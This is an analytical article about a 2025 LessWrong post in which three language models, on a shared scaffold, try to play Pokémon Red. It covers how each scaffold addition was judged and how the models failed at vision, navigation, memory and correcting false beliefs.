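# Research notes on Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 playing Pokémon Red, published by Julian Bradshaw

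## Who wrote the notes and what was run

*Research Notes* (2025) is an informal account of three large language models trying to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Nintendo Game Boy game. Julian Bradshaw published it on 21 April 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They were among the strongest models at the time, but newer ones have long since replaced them.

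In a disclaimer at the top of the notes, Bradshaw attributes them to a friend who wishes to remain anonymous and claims only some editing. The friend also built the software and did the runs. The project started from public code by David Hershey at Anthropic, and Bradshaw (2025) credited the friend with everything added to it in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, when the project's code came out on 27 April. The "I" in the notes is the friend, so "a recent post my friend wrote" refers to a post by Bradshaw.

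The main finding is that a model's progress in the game depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that shows the model the game, stores its notes and carries out its commands. On substantially the same scaffold, all three models were bad at seeing the screen and navigating, and they held on to mistaken beliefs. The author could not name a clear winner.

### The game

Pokémon Red shows its world from above, as a grid of square tiles. The player moves a character from tile to tile with the direction buttons, presses A to talk to people or pick things up, and fights turn-based battles with a team of captured creatures. Walls, trees and water block the way. Each of the eight bosses, called gym leaders, gives the player a badge when beaten, and the number of badges is the usual measure of progress. The game is long for a machine to play. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*,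 Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) put its length at tens of thousands of steps. Their program, which learned by trial and error on the game itself, completed only an initial part, up to the town of Cerulean City.

Only the early route matters for the notes. The character starts in an upstairs bedroom with a staircase in the back right corner. Downstairs, the front door leads to Pallet Town. In the grass north of town, the player meets Professor Oak, who offers a choice of three starter Pokémon in his laboratory. In Viridian City, the next town, the player gets a parcel and must carry it back to Oak. After that come Viridian Forest, a maze, and Pewter City, which has the first gym. Mt. Moon, a cave with several levels, lies between Pewter and Cerulean City.

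### Why people were watching

Anthropic used Pokémon Red to present Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) plots milestones in the game against the number of interactions a model needed to reach them. An older model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, never left the house in Pallet Town. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders, which Anthropic took as a sign that it could keep working at an open-ended task.

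The test had begun as Hershey's side project in June 2024. Hershey works with Anthropic's customers, many of whom build agents (systems in which a model carries out a long task by itself), and he wanted a place to practise. In an interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), he said that most tests of language models pose a question and grade the answer. Very few measure whether a model can take in new information and stay coherent over ten hours of work, he explained, because that much work is hard to grade. Pokémon is useful because it is easy to see when the model has beaten a gym leader. When the new model was released, he put the game on the streaming site Twitch as ClaudePlaysPokemon. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that part of the inspiration was a 2014 stream on which 1.16 million people jointly steered the same game by typing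 into a chat box. Hershey said about 1,500 people were still watching his stream after the model had spent two days stuck in one spot.

Bradshaw was less impressed by the three badges. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, published in March, Bradshaw (2025) accepted Anthropic's data but pointed out that Claude took about 35,000 steps to earn the third badge. A step, which Bradshaw calls an "action", is one cycle in which the model reads the state of the game, reasons about it, often for several paragraphs, and sends some input. The stream was running at roughly 250 steps an hour (12,000 in 48 hours), so 35,000 steps would take about 140 hours. By the figure Bradshaw used, the average person finishes the entire game in 26 hours. Bradshaw called Claude's progress worse than a six-year-old's, and blamed poor memory and weak "executive function", the ability to set goals, rank them and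 pay attention to them.

Readers objected to the figure of 26 hours for an average human to finish the game, which comes from a website on playing times. One commenter doubted that it describes an average human at all, and remembered getting stuck in the first room at the age of eight or nine because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave. Bradshaw conceded that the figure leans towards people who play a lot of games, but answered that a person gets out of trouble by trying new things and learning from mistakes. The objection to the figure seems right, but even an average adult who needed three times as long would finish the whole game in 78 hours, while Claude had three of the eight badges after 140.

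By April there was a second stream, GeminiPlaysPokemon. Joel Z, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, set it up after seeing Hershey's project. Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical version of the game. It had got almost twice as far as Claude in about 68,000 steps, compared with about 215,000 for Claude's run, and Google employees promoted the result. Bradshaw (2025) argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* on 19 April that the two streams could not show which model was the better player, because each model used its own scaffold.

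According to the notes, the scaffolds for Claude and Gemini had the same broad parts, including screenshots with extra information drawn on them, facts taken from the game's memory, a place to save notes and some help with finding paths. But Gemini received more detailed text labels and a small text map, which help a model that reads the screen badly, as both did. Claude had a tool that walked the character to any reachable tile it picked on the screen. Joel Z was also still changing Gemini's scaffold during the run. On 14 April he added a second copy of Gemini solely to plan paths, which the main model used to solve a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. Luck also affected progress. Claude had taken very different amounts of time to get out of Mt. Moon on different attempts, and Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, perhaps a year of running. Joel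 Z asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark and attributed Gemini's lead to a "better framework".

The Google manager who publicised Gemini's progress mentioned the "different agent harness" ("harness" is another word for scaffold) in the same message, so one commenter called all this a straw man. But that mention doesn't show how much of the lead came from the scaffold, which was Bradshaw's question. Another commenter said Bradshaw was wrong to count pathfinding in Claude's favour, because Claude's path tool reaches only tiles on the screen, while Gemini's can cross half a map. If so, the April post's conclusion is stronger, because even more of Gemini's lead could have come from its tools.

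The natural fix is to run several models on the same scaffold. Bradshaw mentioned in the same post that a friend was doing this, and he published the notes two days later. Their author describes the scaffold as "substantively identical" for Claude, Gemini and o3, apart from technical differences in how each model received its text and screenshots.

### One step of the scaffold

The author started from a stripped-down version of the stream's software that Hershey had made public. Hershey calls it a minimal implementation in the accompanying description, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, and the code is short enough that a reader can follow it through a full step. The game runs in PyBoy, an emulator that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer.

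At each step, the scaffold takes a screenshot from the emulator, then reads facts about the game, such as the character's exact location, from the emulated console's working memory (RAM). It sends both to Claude, which replies with an explanation of what it is about to do and a command, such as pressing a certain button. The scaffold then carries out the command in the emulator. The program stops after ten steps unless the user asks for more.

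The second part of that cycle is there because models of early 2025 were poor at reading pixel art, whereas a human player needs only the screen. Engadget reported that Hershey let Claude read the game's memory so that a misread screen would confuse it less. A location taken from memory is correct even if the model misreads the picture. The same article describes one step that viewers of the stream saw, in which Claude wrote that it had met a wild Zubat on the way to tile (24,24) and ought to flee to conserve resources, then pressed a single button. The model receives nothing between screenshots, so it does not see the character walk or hear the sound the game makes when the character bumps into a tree. When a move is blocked, the model gets only a new screenshot that looks much like the last one.

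A language model keeps no memory of earlier steps, so the scaffold has to send it the conversation history each time. Every step adds a screenshot, some text and a reply, and the history eventually outgrows the context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once. About three days into the stream, Hershey said in an interview that there had already been 16,884 steps.

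The usual solution is to summarize the context. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an analysis of the early stream by a viewer, michaelyliu6, describes how this worked there. When the history passes a set number of turns, the scaffold prompts the model to write a detailed account of recent events. It then deletes the full history and starts a new one with that account, as if it were the model's first message. Hershey said the stream did this every 30 steps and compared the movement to an accordion. Anything the model leaves out of its summary is lost unless it has saved it in a separate store of notes, which the stream provided for this reason. The runs in the research notes relied on summaries too, and these came noticeably more often with o3 because its reasoning used up so much of the window.

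According to a footnote in the notes, Hershey's public starter code is not the full scaffold used on the ClaudePlaysPokemon stream. The author also added a good deal to it, including labels on the screenshot and a second model call that gives hints. The author and the stream ran the same Claude model with different scaffolds, so results from one do not carry over directly to the other.

### How far the runs went and what they cost

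The author's own runs cover only the opening of the game: the bedroom, the front door, Oak's laboratory, Viridian City and Viridian Forest. The author still wanted to see how the scaffold would handle Mt. Moon. The stories from later places, such as Cerulean City and the ship S.S. Anne, come from watching Claude on Hershey's stream. The author gives no tally of runs for each model and no table of how many steps each took to reach a given place. The notes describe what happened, sometimes with a rough count ("on one of several tries"). The author also kept changing the scaffold and its instructions, so an early observation about one model and a late one about another may rest on different versions. This evidence is enough to establish that certain failures occur, and that they occur in models from three companies. It only weakly supports claims about how often they occur or about small differences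 between the models.

Cost explains much of this. Bradshaw estimates that 2,000 steps cost about $30 and took a few hours to run. In that many steps, a typical model would choose its starter and reach Viridian City to pick up Oak's parcel, or else make a decent attempt at Viridian Forest. Bradshaw is also reluctant to run 50,000 steps, at about $1,500, just to get through Mt. Moon. That is three cents a step, twice the rate of the first estimate. According to a picture caption, the 800 steps o3 took because of a mistaken idea of where a Pokémon Center was cost "like $100", which is more than twelve cents a step. Perhaps o3 was much more expensive to run than the other two models, but Bradshaw does not break the price down by model, and all of these are offhand estimates.

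Even at the lowest rate, a cent and a half per step, the 215,000 steps that Claude had taken on the stream by 19 April would have cost someone paying privately over $3,000, and that run was nowhere near the end of the game. The author therefore spent the time finding out what helps a model make progress, rather than just leaving one running. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (Bradshaw and a friend, 2026) recounts that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red a year later, each on its own stream. In December 2025, a reply in the discussion under *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) still gave time and expense as the reasons no one had run all the models through the full game on one scaffold.

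The author cites general interest as one reason for the project, and found along the way that the game is a good way to learn how these models behave. The author was also irritated that ClaudePlaysPokemon kept getting permanently stuck, and wanted to know whether there were "relatively 'non-cheaty' ways" to get a model moving again. By the author's standard, a fair scaffold may make up for things a model was clearly not built for, such as long-term memory or good vision, as long as it leaves the reasoning and decisions mostly to the model. The author was unsure where that line falls, and asked readers whether one early addition was already too much handholding.

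## Building the scaffold and judging each addition

*Research Notes* uses a fairness rule under which a scaffold may make up for what a model was not built to do but should leave most of the thinking to the model. The rule is easy to apply to memory, because a store of facts fills a real gap in a language model's design. Vision is harder, because companies train these models on images, so reading pixel art is part of what they were built to do, even though they do it badly. If every weakness counted as a gap in the design, the rule would permit any help.

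The scaffold has a tool that lets the model attach a permanent text label to a map coordinate, for instance to record which two places a door connects. To get the models to use it, the author had to tell them to place a label each time they went through a door, staircase or other transition, because nothing else indicates to a model that this matters. The author asks readers whether that instruction is fair handholding.

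Storing the label is plainly a substitute for memory. The instruction goes further, because deciding what is worth writing down takes judgement, and here the author decides for the model. But a person who has just used a door remembers it without deciding to, so the instruction only restores part of ordinary memory. It also contains no fact about any particular door, and the model still has to find the door and notice where it leads. The instruction therefore seems acceptable by the author's own rule. The author's instruction that the doors of buildings are at the bottom is harder to defend. This is a fact about the game (though not true of every building) that a person would learn from the first few houses.

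Bradshaw was stricter about scaffolding. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he argued that with too much scaffolding a test hardly measures the model at all, and he quoted Hershey, who had tried not to "hyper engineer" his own scaffold. A commenter on the notes preferred VideoGameBench, a new test that gives models only a basic scaffold. The notes' author aimed instead to coach a model as far through the game as possible by reasonably fair means, and by the end was "pretty willing to bend the rules a bit".

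### Judging by watching

The author first ran Claude 3.7 on Hershey's starter code and looked for recurring mistakes, then changed the software or the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every call) and watched again. The author did not run a controlled comparison, in which the same model plays the same stretch many times with an addition and many times without it.

Watching a model play can show that a constant mistake has become rare, but it is a poor way to measure a modest improvement because luck affects the results so much. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, on one fixed scaffold. It took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes to beat the first gym leader. With that much variation, a single run could hide the benefit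 of an addition that made a model twice as fast, or make a useless addition look excellent.

### Coordinates, labels and visited tiles

The navigation tool walks the character to a tile that the model picks on the screen. After the author turned it on, Claude almost never used it, and when it did, it used it badly because it could not identify the tiles correctly. The author then wrote the grid coordinates onto the screenshot, as both livestreams already did, and this largely fixed the tile errors. The evidence for that effect is fairly good, since a model can hardly name a tile correctly without coordinates in the picture. But Claude still used the tool only now and then. The author came to see it mostly as a convenience for viewers because it speeds up the walking, although it occasionally took the character past a small obstacle that had held the model up.

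The coordinates also made the permanent labels possible. The scaffold sends each label to the model as text and prints it on the screenshot at the right tile. Bradshaw called the benefits "immediate but marginal". For example, Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, where players heal their Pokémon, and stopped getting lost on the way in.

Labels can also mislead the model. In rare cases, a model labelled a random piece of ground as an entrance, and the mistake could distract it for up to hundreds of steps. Other errors disappear if the next context summary leaves them out, but the scaffold prints a wrong label again at every step. Stern wording in the system prompt discouraged such labels. The notes include no count of good and bad labels, so the claim that labels help overall rests on an impression.

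Another addition imitated a person's memory of where they have been. The scaffold drew green boxes on the tiles the character had visited recently and listed the same tiles as text. The model could also use the "mark_checkpoint" tool to record progress. If too long passed without a checkpoint, the scaffold drew blue boxes on every tile the character had ever visited in the area, to encourage the model to explore unvisited tiles. This worked "only slightly", because the model mostly went to places it had already chosen.

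The blue boxes became more useful in Viridian Forest once the author told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search" in mazes. In this standard programming method, the searcher follows one path until it reaches a dead end or places already visited, then goes back to the last junction with an untried branch and takes that. The method needs a reliable record of visited places, which the blue boxes provide. Claude made a credible attempt at it but lost confidence just short of the exit.

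The author was intrigued that a tip phrased in programming terms had such a big effect. Perhaps Claude knew the procedure well from code and needed only its name. That guess is reasonable, but the evidence for the effect is weak, because the author describes only one such attempt, in one maze, and it failed. Claude's times in Mt. Moon had also varied greatly on the livestream without such advice.

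### Colours on the screen

The author went without the coloured overlay used on the ClaudePlaysPokemon stream for some time, but eventually concluded that it was necessary. The models kept trying to walk through tables to reach the people behind them, and they regularly mistook open ground for buildings. The overlay uses the game's own data to mark impassable tiles red and open tiles cyan.

The overlay reduced both mistakes but did not eliminate them. Gemini or Claude would still call a patch of open ground a building and walk up and down looking for its door, even though the system prompt explained that buildings are large objects with several red squares. The evidence for the overlay is still stronger than for most of the additions. Bradshaw reports that without it all three models spent considerable time walking into walls. That mistake was so frequent that the overlay's effect on it can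 be seen without statistics, although they would be needed to estimate the size of the effect.

Models also spent a long time trying to enter real buildings from every side. Bradshaw writes that the advice to look for doors at the bottom "helps a lot". Because the overlay and the advice were used together, the notes do not separate their effects.

### The critic

Because of the trouble with buildings, the author added a critic, a second model call that gives hints. Both livestreams already had one. The critic runs whenever the scaffold summarizes the conversation history. Its own system prompt contains instructions to look for common signs that the player model is stuck, and can also include advice on how to direct another model. The author named the critic "Critique Claude", "Guide Gemini" or "Oversight o3", depending on which model was playing.

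The critic was sometimes very helpful in getting a model out of a loop. But it reads the main conversation, and it occasionally repeated the player model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) back to it as advice. This made the player model's mistakes seem independently confirmed.

The author judged that the critic helped more than it hurt on average, but gave no count of the loops it ended or the errors it spread, so the claim has only weak support. According to a reply under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, ClaudePlaysPokemon has since dropped its critic, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game without one. Opus 4.7 is a much stronger model, so its success is little evidence of what Claude 3.7 needed.

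### Maps drawn by the models

The author spent much of the remaining time on maps. The models were given a notepad where they could draw their surroundings as an ASCII map, a grid of keyboard characters. The maps were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. The author called the feature "a total loss", thought it probably did more harm than good, and planned to turn it off.

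Poor vision explained only part of the models' trouble with navigation. In some attempts the author replaced the screenshot with a collision map from the game's memory, which shows which tiles block the character. The models still could not turn this into a map they could navigate by, so they had trouble keeping track of positions even when they did not have to read a picture. Two days before the notes were published, Bradshaw had relayed the author's early opinion that Gemini was notably better than the other models at making its own map. The two judgements are consistent if Gemini's maps were better than the others' but still not good enough to navigate by.

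The notepad, which probably did harm, was on during many of the test runs used to judge other additions, so some of those additions may have looked weaker than they were.

By then the author considered navigation the biggest obstacle to efficient progress, matched only by the models' limited reasoning and grasp of reality. The next idea was a "Navigation Claude", a separate model call that would receive a map of explored ground and a goal, and only give directions. The author admitted this was "a lot of spoon-feeding".

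### The version of 27 April 2025

Six days after the notes, a cleaned-up version of the code came out with several new parts. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* says these parts help "somewhat" but do not make the models amazing at the game. This assessment covers all the parts together, so it gives little idea of what any one of them contributed.

This version replaces the coloured squares with words. The scaffold prints "Impassable" on tiles that block the character, "Explored" on tiles it has visited and "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored tile. A printed word puts the meaning on the tile itself, so the model doesn't have to see a colour, recall what it stands for and apply that to the right tile. The author found that "CHECK HERE" helped, but could not say why. Perhaps it works better than the blue boxes, which only marked visited tiles, because it directs the model to unexplored ones.

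A commenter running similar tests, mostly with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed that mentioning a feature such as the red exit mat, even without saying where it was, often led the model to start seeing and using it. This is informal support from a second person, but neither person compared runs with and without the words. "CHECK HERE" also stretches the fairness rule a little, because it recommends an action rather than recording a fact as "Explored" does.

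The critic now works through three prompts. The first gives it facts about the current state of the game, tells it how far to trust each source of information, and asks for a summary. The ranking runs as follows:

- Data from the game's memory: trust practically always.
- The model's own knowledge of the game from training: mostly trust.
- Map labels that the model made itself: do not trust.
- The model's own vision: mostly distrust.

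In the second prompt, the critic is told to remove inconsistencies from the summary, and only in the third does it address the player model. If a label puts a door where the game's memory shows solid wall, the critic must follow the ranking, trust the game's memory and drop the door before it gives any advice. This step is meant to address the earlier problem of repeated hallucinations, but the notes give no figures on how often it worked.

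The labels rank low, even though they were the author's first original addition and the scaffold still prints them on the map. The ranking also replaces some of the model's own reasoning, because the model would otherwise have to decide which of two conflicting sources to believe. The three models often got that decision wrong.

The Navigation Claude idea was kept in an altered form. A tool called "detailed_navigation" hands control to another model, which explores by depth-first search, talks to the characters it meets and tries to leave each map. Unlike the adviser in the original plan, this model isn't given the goal. That may be an advantage, because it can't fixate on looking for the goal in the wrong place. The new version also encourages the player model to track its progress with a running list of major checkpoints, such as leaving the house or beating a gym leader.

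### The collision map and automatic walking

The models could not draw a useful map, so code in the new version generates a collision map, updates it automatically and sends it to the model as text. A number on each open tile shows how many moves away it is.

A made-up example on nine tiles shows what this does. Coordinates give the column, then the row, counting from the top left. The player is at (0,1) and wants to reach (2,1). The tiles at (1,0) and (1,1) are walls.

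| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | wall | 5 |
| Row 1 | 0 (player) | wall | 4 (goal) |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The numbering can start with 0 on the player's tile and spread outwards. The open tiles directly above and below the player get 1. The only new tile bordering those, (1,2), gets 2. Then (2,2) gets 3, the goal gets 4, and the last tile, above the goal, gets 5.

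The goal is two tiles to the right of the player, so a model that goes by direction alone will press right and hit the wall. The real route is down, right, right, up. To find it on the map, the model starts at the goal and keeps stepping to a neighbouring tile with the next lower number, from 4 down to 0, then reverses the route. It has to start from the goal because two tiles next to the player are numbered 1, and the upper one is a dead end.

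The code now detects the walls, remembers them and searches for the shortest way around. The model still has to choose the goal, trace the numbers and turn the route into button presses. Models that struggled with anything beyond a straight line can still get these steps wrong. A later update replaced the grid with pure coordinates, which worked better. The suggested reason is the tokenizer, which cuts text into chunks before the model processes it. Those chunks may not line up with the columns of a grid, while a coordinate states a tile's position directly.

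With automatic walking, the model chooses any known coordinate on the map, on or off the screen, and the software finds a route and walks the character there. Of all the additions, this one goes furthest beyond helping with memory and vision, because planning a route around obstacles is a kind of reasoning.

### Controlled tests of similar additions

Other researchers have since measured comparable kinds of help by switching them on and off. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, tested a perception module and a memory module on four puzzle games. The perception module turns the board into text with exact positions, such as "Box at (2,3)", and can also draw grid lines and coordinates on the picture. The memory module stores recent moves and asks the model to reflect on the last one. Each model had three runs per setting.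 These are average scores for two of the models from the notes, on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and Candy Crush, a game of matching sweets:

| | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Candy Crush | 126 | 187 | 270 | 484 |
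| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Candy Crush | 177 | 94 | 387 | 416 |

Gemini's jump on Sokoban supports the idea behind the collision map, that exact positions in text help a model that reads pictures badly. But the same module alone did little for Claude on that game, and Claude needed both modules to make any real progress. The value of an addition therefore depends on the model and on the rest of the scaffold. Most additions to the Pokémon scaffold were made on top of earlier ones, so their separate effects are hard to recover.

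Three runs is also a small sample. Claude averaged 270 on Candy Crush, with a spread of plus or minus 240. Prompt wording adds more noise. Zhang and colleagues found that scores could vary by more than one standard deviation even with carefully written prompts. Several of the author's additions worked only after changes to the system prompt, so part of their apparent effect may come from the wording.

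The evidence for scaffolding as a whole is much stronger. Karten and colleagues found that leading models with no scaffold completed effectively none of the route to the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Models that succeeded with a scaffold designed for the game did badly with general-purpose programming scaffolds.

The critic, the depth-first advice and "CHECK HERE" are the additions that most need a controlled test, because the author credits each with an improvement that can't be measured by occasional watching. The test could stop at Viridian City, which takes about $30 per run to reach. Ten runs with an addition and ten without it would cost about $600 for one model, less than half the estimated price of getting through Mt. Moon once. A year later, a commenter under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* was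 still asking for systematic tests of which scaffold changes help, "perhaps on a simpler task".

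## How the models failed and how it showed

*Research Notes* sorts the failures into four groups: poor vision, poor spatial reasoning, a lack of memory and a weak "grasp on reality". The groups overlap. A model that mistakes a bed for a staircase has misread the image, but poor vision alone would not explain why it is still circling the bed two hundred steps later.

### Seeing the screen

In the opening bedroom, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and usually o3 headed straight for the bed in the lower left or the plant in the lower right, confidently stating that the stairs were there. They then wandered, typically for 50 to 70 steps, until they found the real staircase more or less by accident.

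In other rooms, the models also confused Poké Balls on the ground with people. In a Pokémon Center they took almost anyone, and even the healing machine, for Nurse Joy, the character who heals the player's team. They also reported computers on empty ground. They made these mistakes even with the coloured overlay marking people in maroon.

The best evidence of near-blindness in the notes is a map Claude drew in Viridian Forest. Bradshaw asked Claude for an ASCII map of its surroundings while the character was standing in tall grass, and Claude drew what was essentially solid forest, with no landmarks. It had mistaken the tall grass on the screen, which the character can walk through, for impassable trees. The map's poor quality alone would prove little about sight, because drawing a map also takes spatial skill, and the models drew bad maps even when they worked from exact data instead of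 a picture.

Bradshaw found Gemini's reputation for better vision only somewhat deserved. Gemini noticed the red mat at a building's exit more consistently than Claude did, and the Pokémon Center much more consistently. It was slightly better at telling characters apart.

o3 is the only model that the author ever saw recognise the staircase and walk directly to it, on one of several tries. The same run then got stuck for a short while at the front door of the house and for a long while in front of the Poké Ball that held its starter. A bedroom contains only a few objects that a model might take for stairs, so one success in several tries may have been luck.

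Nobody in the discussion could explain why pixel art is so hard for these models. One commenter found it odd that o3 could be "scarily good" at guessing where someone took a photograph and yet fail on a simple game screen. Another suspected that most images in the training data are photographs, and that models receive pictures at such low resolution that screenshots become unreadable. The resolution explanation doesn't fit this case well, because a Game Boy screen has only 160 by 144 pixels and so has little detail to lose.

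### Finding a way around

Even with coordinates on the screenshot and instructions on basic navigation, all three models were "hopeless" at any route more complicated than a straight line. Bradshaw discusses these navigation failures briefly and gives no example of a model's faulty reasoning about a route.

The commenter who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an example from Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red. The model correctly placed its character at (8,2) and the person it was trying to talk to below, at (8,3), but then chose to move up to (8,1), so misreading the screen did not cause the error. The commenter added that Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually carry out a plan, and that the problem was the plans themselves.

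This weakness is easy to miss on the ClaudePlaysPokemon stream because the stream's navigation tool plans the route when the character walks neatly around a table.

### Memory without a sense of time

Memory worried Bradshaw less than the other problems, because a conversation history with occasional summaries makes up for most of the models' memory limits. A less obvious remaining problem is that a model can't directly track how long it has been working on something, so a puzzle solution that took many hours doesn't stand out as valuable. The model often fails to write it down and loses it at the next summary.

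Bradshaw's private scaffold lacked the elaborate memory systems of the two livestreams, so Bradshaw had little direct experience of this problem and relied on casual viewing. A commenter who had watched the Claude stream described it in more detail. While Claude is stuck, it keeps writing notes about its wrong ideas. When it finally tries the right thing, the step seems easy and gets one note at most, so the notes fill up with failed ideas.

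The notes then affect where the model goes. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* had seen Claude reach a ladder in Mt. Moon that it rarely found, then promptly decide to go back and check whether another ladder, which it had visited hundreds of times, led anywhere. The commenter thought Claude was drawn to places that its notes mentioned often, which is the opposite of how a person should explore. This is only one viewer's interpretation, but it would explain why a bigger notebook could make a stuck model worse.

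### Holding on to false beliefs

Bradshaw describes the models as having a weak grasp on reality, meaning that they can't tell what is definitely or probably true from what is unlikely or impossible. The scaffold reads the player's location from the game's memory and passes it to the model as a short text tag. Without the tag, the models freely made up a location and acted on it. With the tag, they often argued that it must be wrong. Bradshaw once saw a model speculate that it had teleported four cities away. Only stern warnings that the tag came straight from memory, and that the model must trust it absolutely, stopped this.

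Misreading the picture may well have started these arguments. But the model also had a plain statement of fact, and it relied on its blurry impression of the picture instead.

The models made a similar mistake in Oak's laboratory. All three had learned in training that the player first meets Professor Oak outdoors, but they would walk into the laboratory and mistake an aide with glasses near the front for Oak. They then spent hundreds of steps in the area trying to advance the story, even after talking to the aide more than once.

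The episodes show that the models often failed to use what they knew about the game, but the author's conclusion that they are "clearly incapable" of treating that knowledge as more credible than random text in their context is too strong. According to another comment on the March post, Claude's system prompt on the livestream includes an instruction to distrust its instincts about the game and rely on its notes, because its knowledge often misled it. Such an instruction would encourage this behaviour, and the author doesn't mention whether the private scaffold had one.

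o3 was the most stubborn of the three. In one run it got the position of the starter Poké Balls wrong by two tiles. It spent hundreds of steps in a narrow part of the laboratory, talking to Oak and to the player's rival, and picking up Charmander, a starter it didn't want. In another, it wandered around the bedroom for hundreds of steps in the belief that the bed was a staircase. In a third case, it took something else for a Pokémon Center for 800 steps. Extra instructions did not cure it.

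Bradshaw thought o3's mistakes lasted longer because it used its conversation history better than the other models did. Once o3 had written down a false position, it reread that position at every later step and treated it as established. Bradshaw thought that wiping the whole context every 1,000 steps or so, if the character had not left a location, might break such a loop.

Gemini also treated obvious mistakes in its history or on its map as fact. Claude did too, but it was noticeably better at occasionally dismissing its earlier claims as nonsense. Bradshaw thought this might be Claude's greatest strength.

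Claude 3.7 may have recovered from mistakes faster partly because it forgot them. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that Claude 3.7 showed little sign of recalling anything older than a few messages, even when the text was still in its context, and a model that ignores its history would ignore its old mistakes too. Forgetting can't be the entire explanation, since Claude had to have its old claims in view to reject them. Of the differences between the models, o3's stubbornness has the best support, because Bradshaw describes three separate episodes of it, while the idea that Claude recovers faster rests on a general impression.

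### The livestream stories

The notes end with a list of mishaps from ClaudePlaysPokemon, which shows what the same weaknesses lead to over a much longer game. The list doesn't help compare Claude with Gemini or o3.

Claude once spent 69 hours around Mt. Moon, partly because it believed it could get past the cave without going through it, and it searched a blank rock wall for the way. According to a viewer's comment on the March post, Claude correctly knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but Route 4 lies on both sides of the cave and the two parts connect only through it. Whenever Claude stumbled into the cave and made good progress, it let its whole team faint on purpose, because the game then sends the player back to an earlier Pokémon Center. It got through after its critic recognised the loop. Claude's knowledge of the game misled it here, which is a reason not to tell a model simply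 to trust what it knows.

In Cerulean City, Claude marked a building called the Trashed House as explored without seeing the back half, where the exit was, and took days to find it. It also insisted that the city's gym was the Trashed House and that the game's memory must be wrong. This was the author's location-tag problem again, on a different scaffold. Later, Claude had instructions to walk "up the gangplank" of the S.S. Anne and made a note to press up, although the ship's entrance was down the screen. By the time the notes were published, Claude had entered Mt. Moon, gotten stuck and dug its way back to the start more than a hundred times, and it was still repeating the loop.

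### People get stuck too

Holding every such mistake against the models would be unfair. The commenter who remembered getting stuck in the first room as a child pointed out that many players had the same trouble, and that the makers of FireRed redrew the exit rug so that it stuck out. Other players had taken the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall, or deleted their saved game because they thought a fainted team meant they had lost. Adults who don't play video games often get stuck in the tutorial. Games feel intuitive to people, another commenter added, because designers test them on people and fix the places where players get stuck, but nobody did that for language models.

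Bradshaw answered that people are much better at getting unstuck, and that even a six-year-old who kept playing for as long as Claude had would do much better. The commenter wasn't sure, because a stuck child can cry until a parent helps and an adult can search the internet, but Claude had to manage alone. The commenter preferred to consider memory, vision and executive function separately, and guessed that only the first two were clearly below human level, so Claude's executive function might even equal a person's.

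The objection works against single mistakes, since missing an unmarked exit is weak evidence about a model if many children missed it too. It works less well against the hundreds of steps spent on Oak's aide, because someone who has talked to the same man several times with no result will usually try something else. One commenter, who had played several games as a child without knowing English by pressing buttons and watching what happened, recalled changing approach after about five similar failures. Bradshaw's comparison is plausible, but nobody has tested it by having a six-year-old play under Claude's conditions.

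### How much was vision and how much reasoning

Some of the models' apparent vision errors in 2025 may have been failures of attention. Gemini 2.5 Flash often saw the red exit mat once the mat was named, which suggests that the image already contained the information it needed. Bradshaw noticed something similar with doors. After trying to enter a building from every side, sometimes for 200 steps, a model would write that on looking carefully it could see the door, and then walk straight in. The models may have been guessing in both cases, since exits and doors tend to be in predictable places, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

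Bad reasoning also occurs without images. Another commenter had built a scaffold for text adventures, games that describe everything in words, and reported the same problems there "without vision problems". The remark is brief and has no data behind it, but it agrees with Bradshaw's failed attempts to get the models to produce a usable map from exact data.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was a better test because its vision had improved. In April, the three Poké Balls on Oak's table had confused every model Bradshaw tried, and some took the wrong starter by accident. Opus 4.5 had no trouble with them. It recognised doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, and no longer mistook other characters for Oak.

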